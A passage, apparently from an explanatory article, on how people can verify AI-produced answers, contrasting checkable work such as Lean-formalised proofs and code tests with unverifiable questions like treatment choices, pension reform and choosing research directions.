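A model's objection can be just as hard to judge as the answer it criticises. Information Age asked GPT-5.6 Sol about the new mathematics, and the model called at least one of the best-known results "a serious hallucination". Someone who can't follow the proof can't tell whether that criticism is right. An objection is more useful if it leads to something a person can check. Hansen's team also asked a version of ChatGPT about the Navier–Stokes paper, and it raised the same concern they had about a particular lemma. Anyone with the right training can compare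 that lemma with the Lean code.

### Tasks that remain out of reach

Some answers can be checked with enough work. The Yang–Mills proof may take years to read, but if OpenAI releases it, someone could translate it into Lean. If a program's tests are weak, someone can write better ones.

Nobody can check the answers to some other questions this way. A patient who asks which of two treatments to choose will see the result of only one, and may recover or get worse for other reasons. A government that asks a model whether to reform its pension system may wait thirty years for the outcome and still disagree about the cause. A tester can look for contradictions in the advice, and another model can criticise it, but consistent advice can be wrong and the second model may miss the same errors.

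Deciding which research approaches are worth pursuing is another such task, and the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did it badly. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. The reviewers could judge the results only because they had already spent months on the same questions, so this kind of review works for questions that people have largely answered. If a model proposed a research programme that no human team had tried, reviewers would have to judge it mostly by how convincing it sounded.
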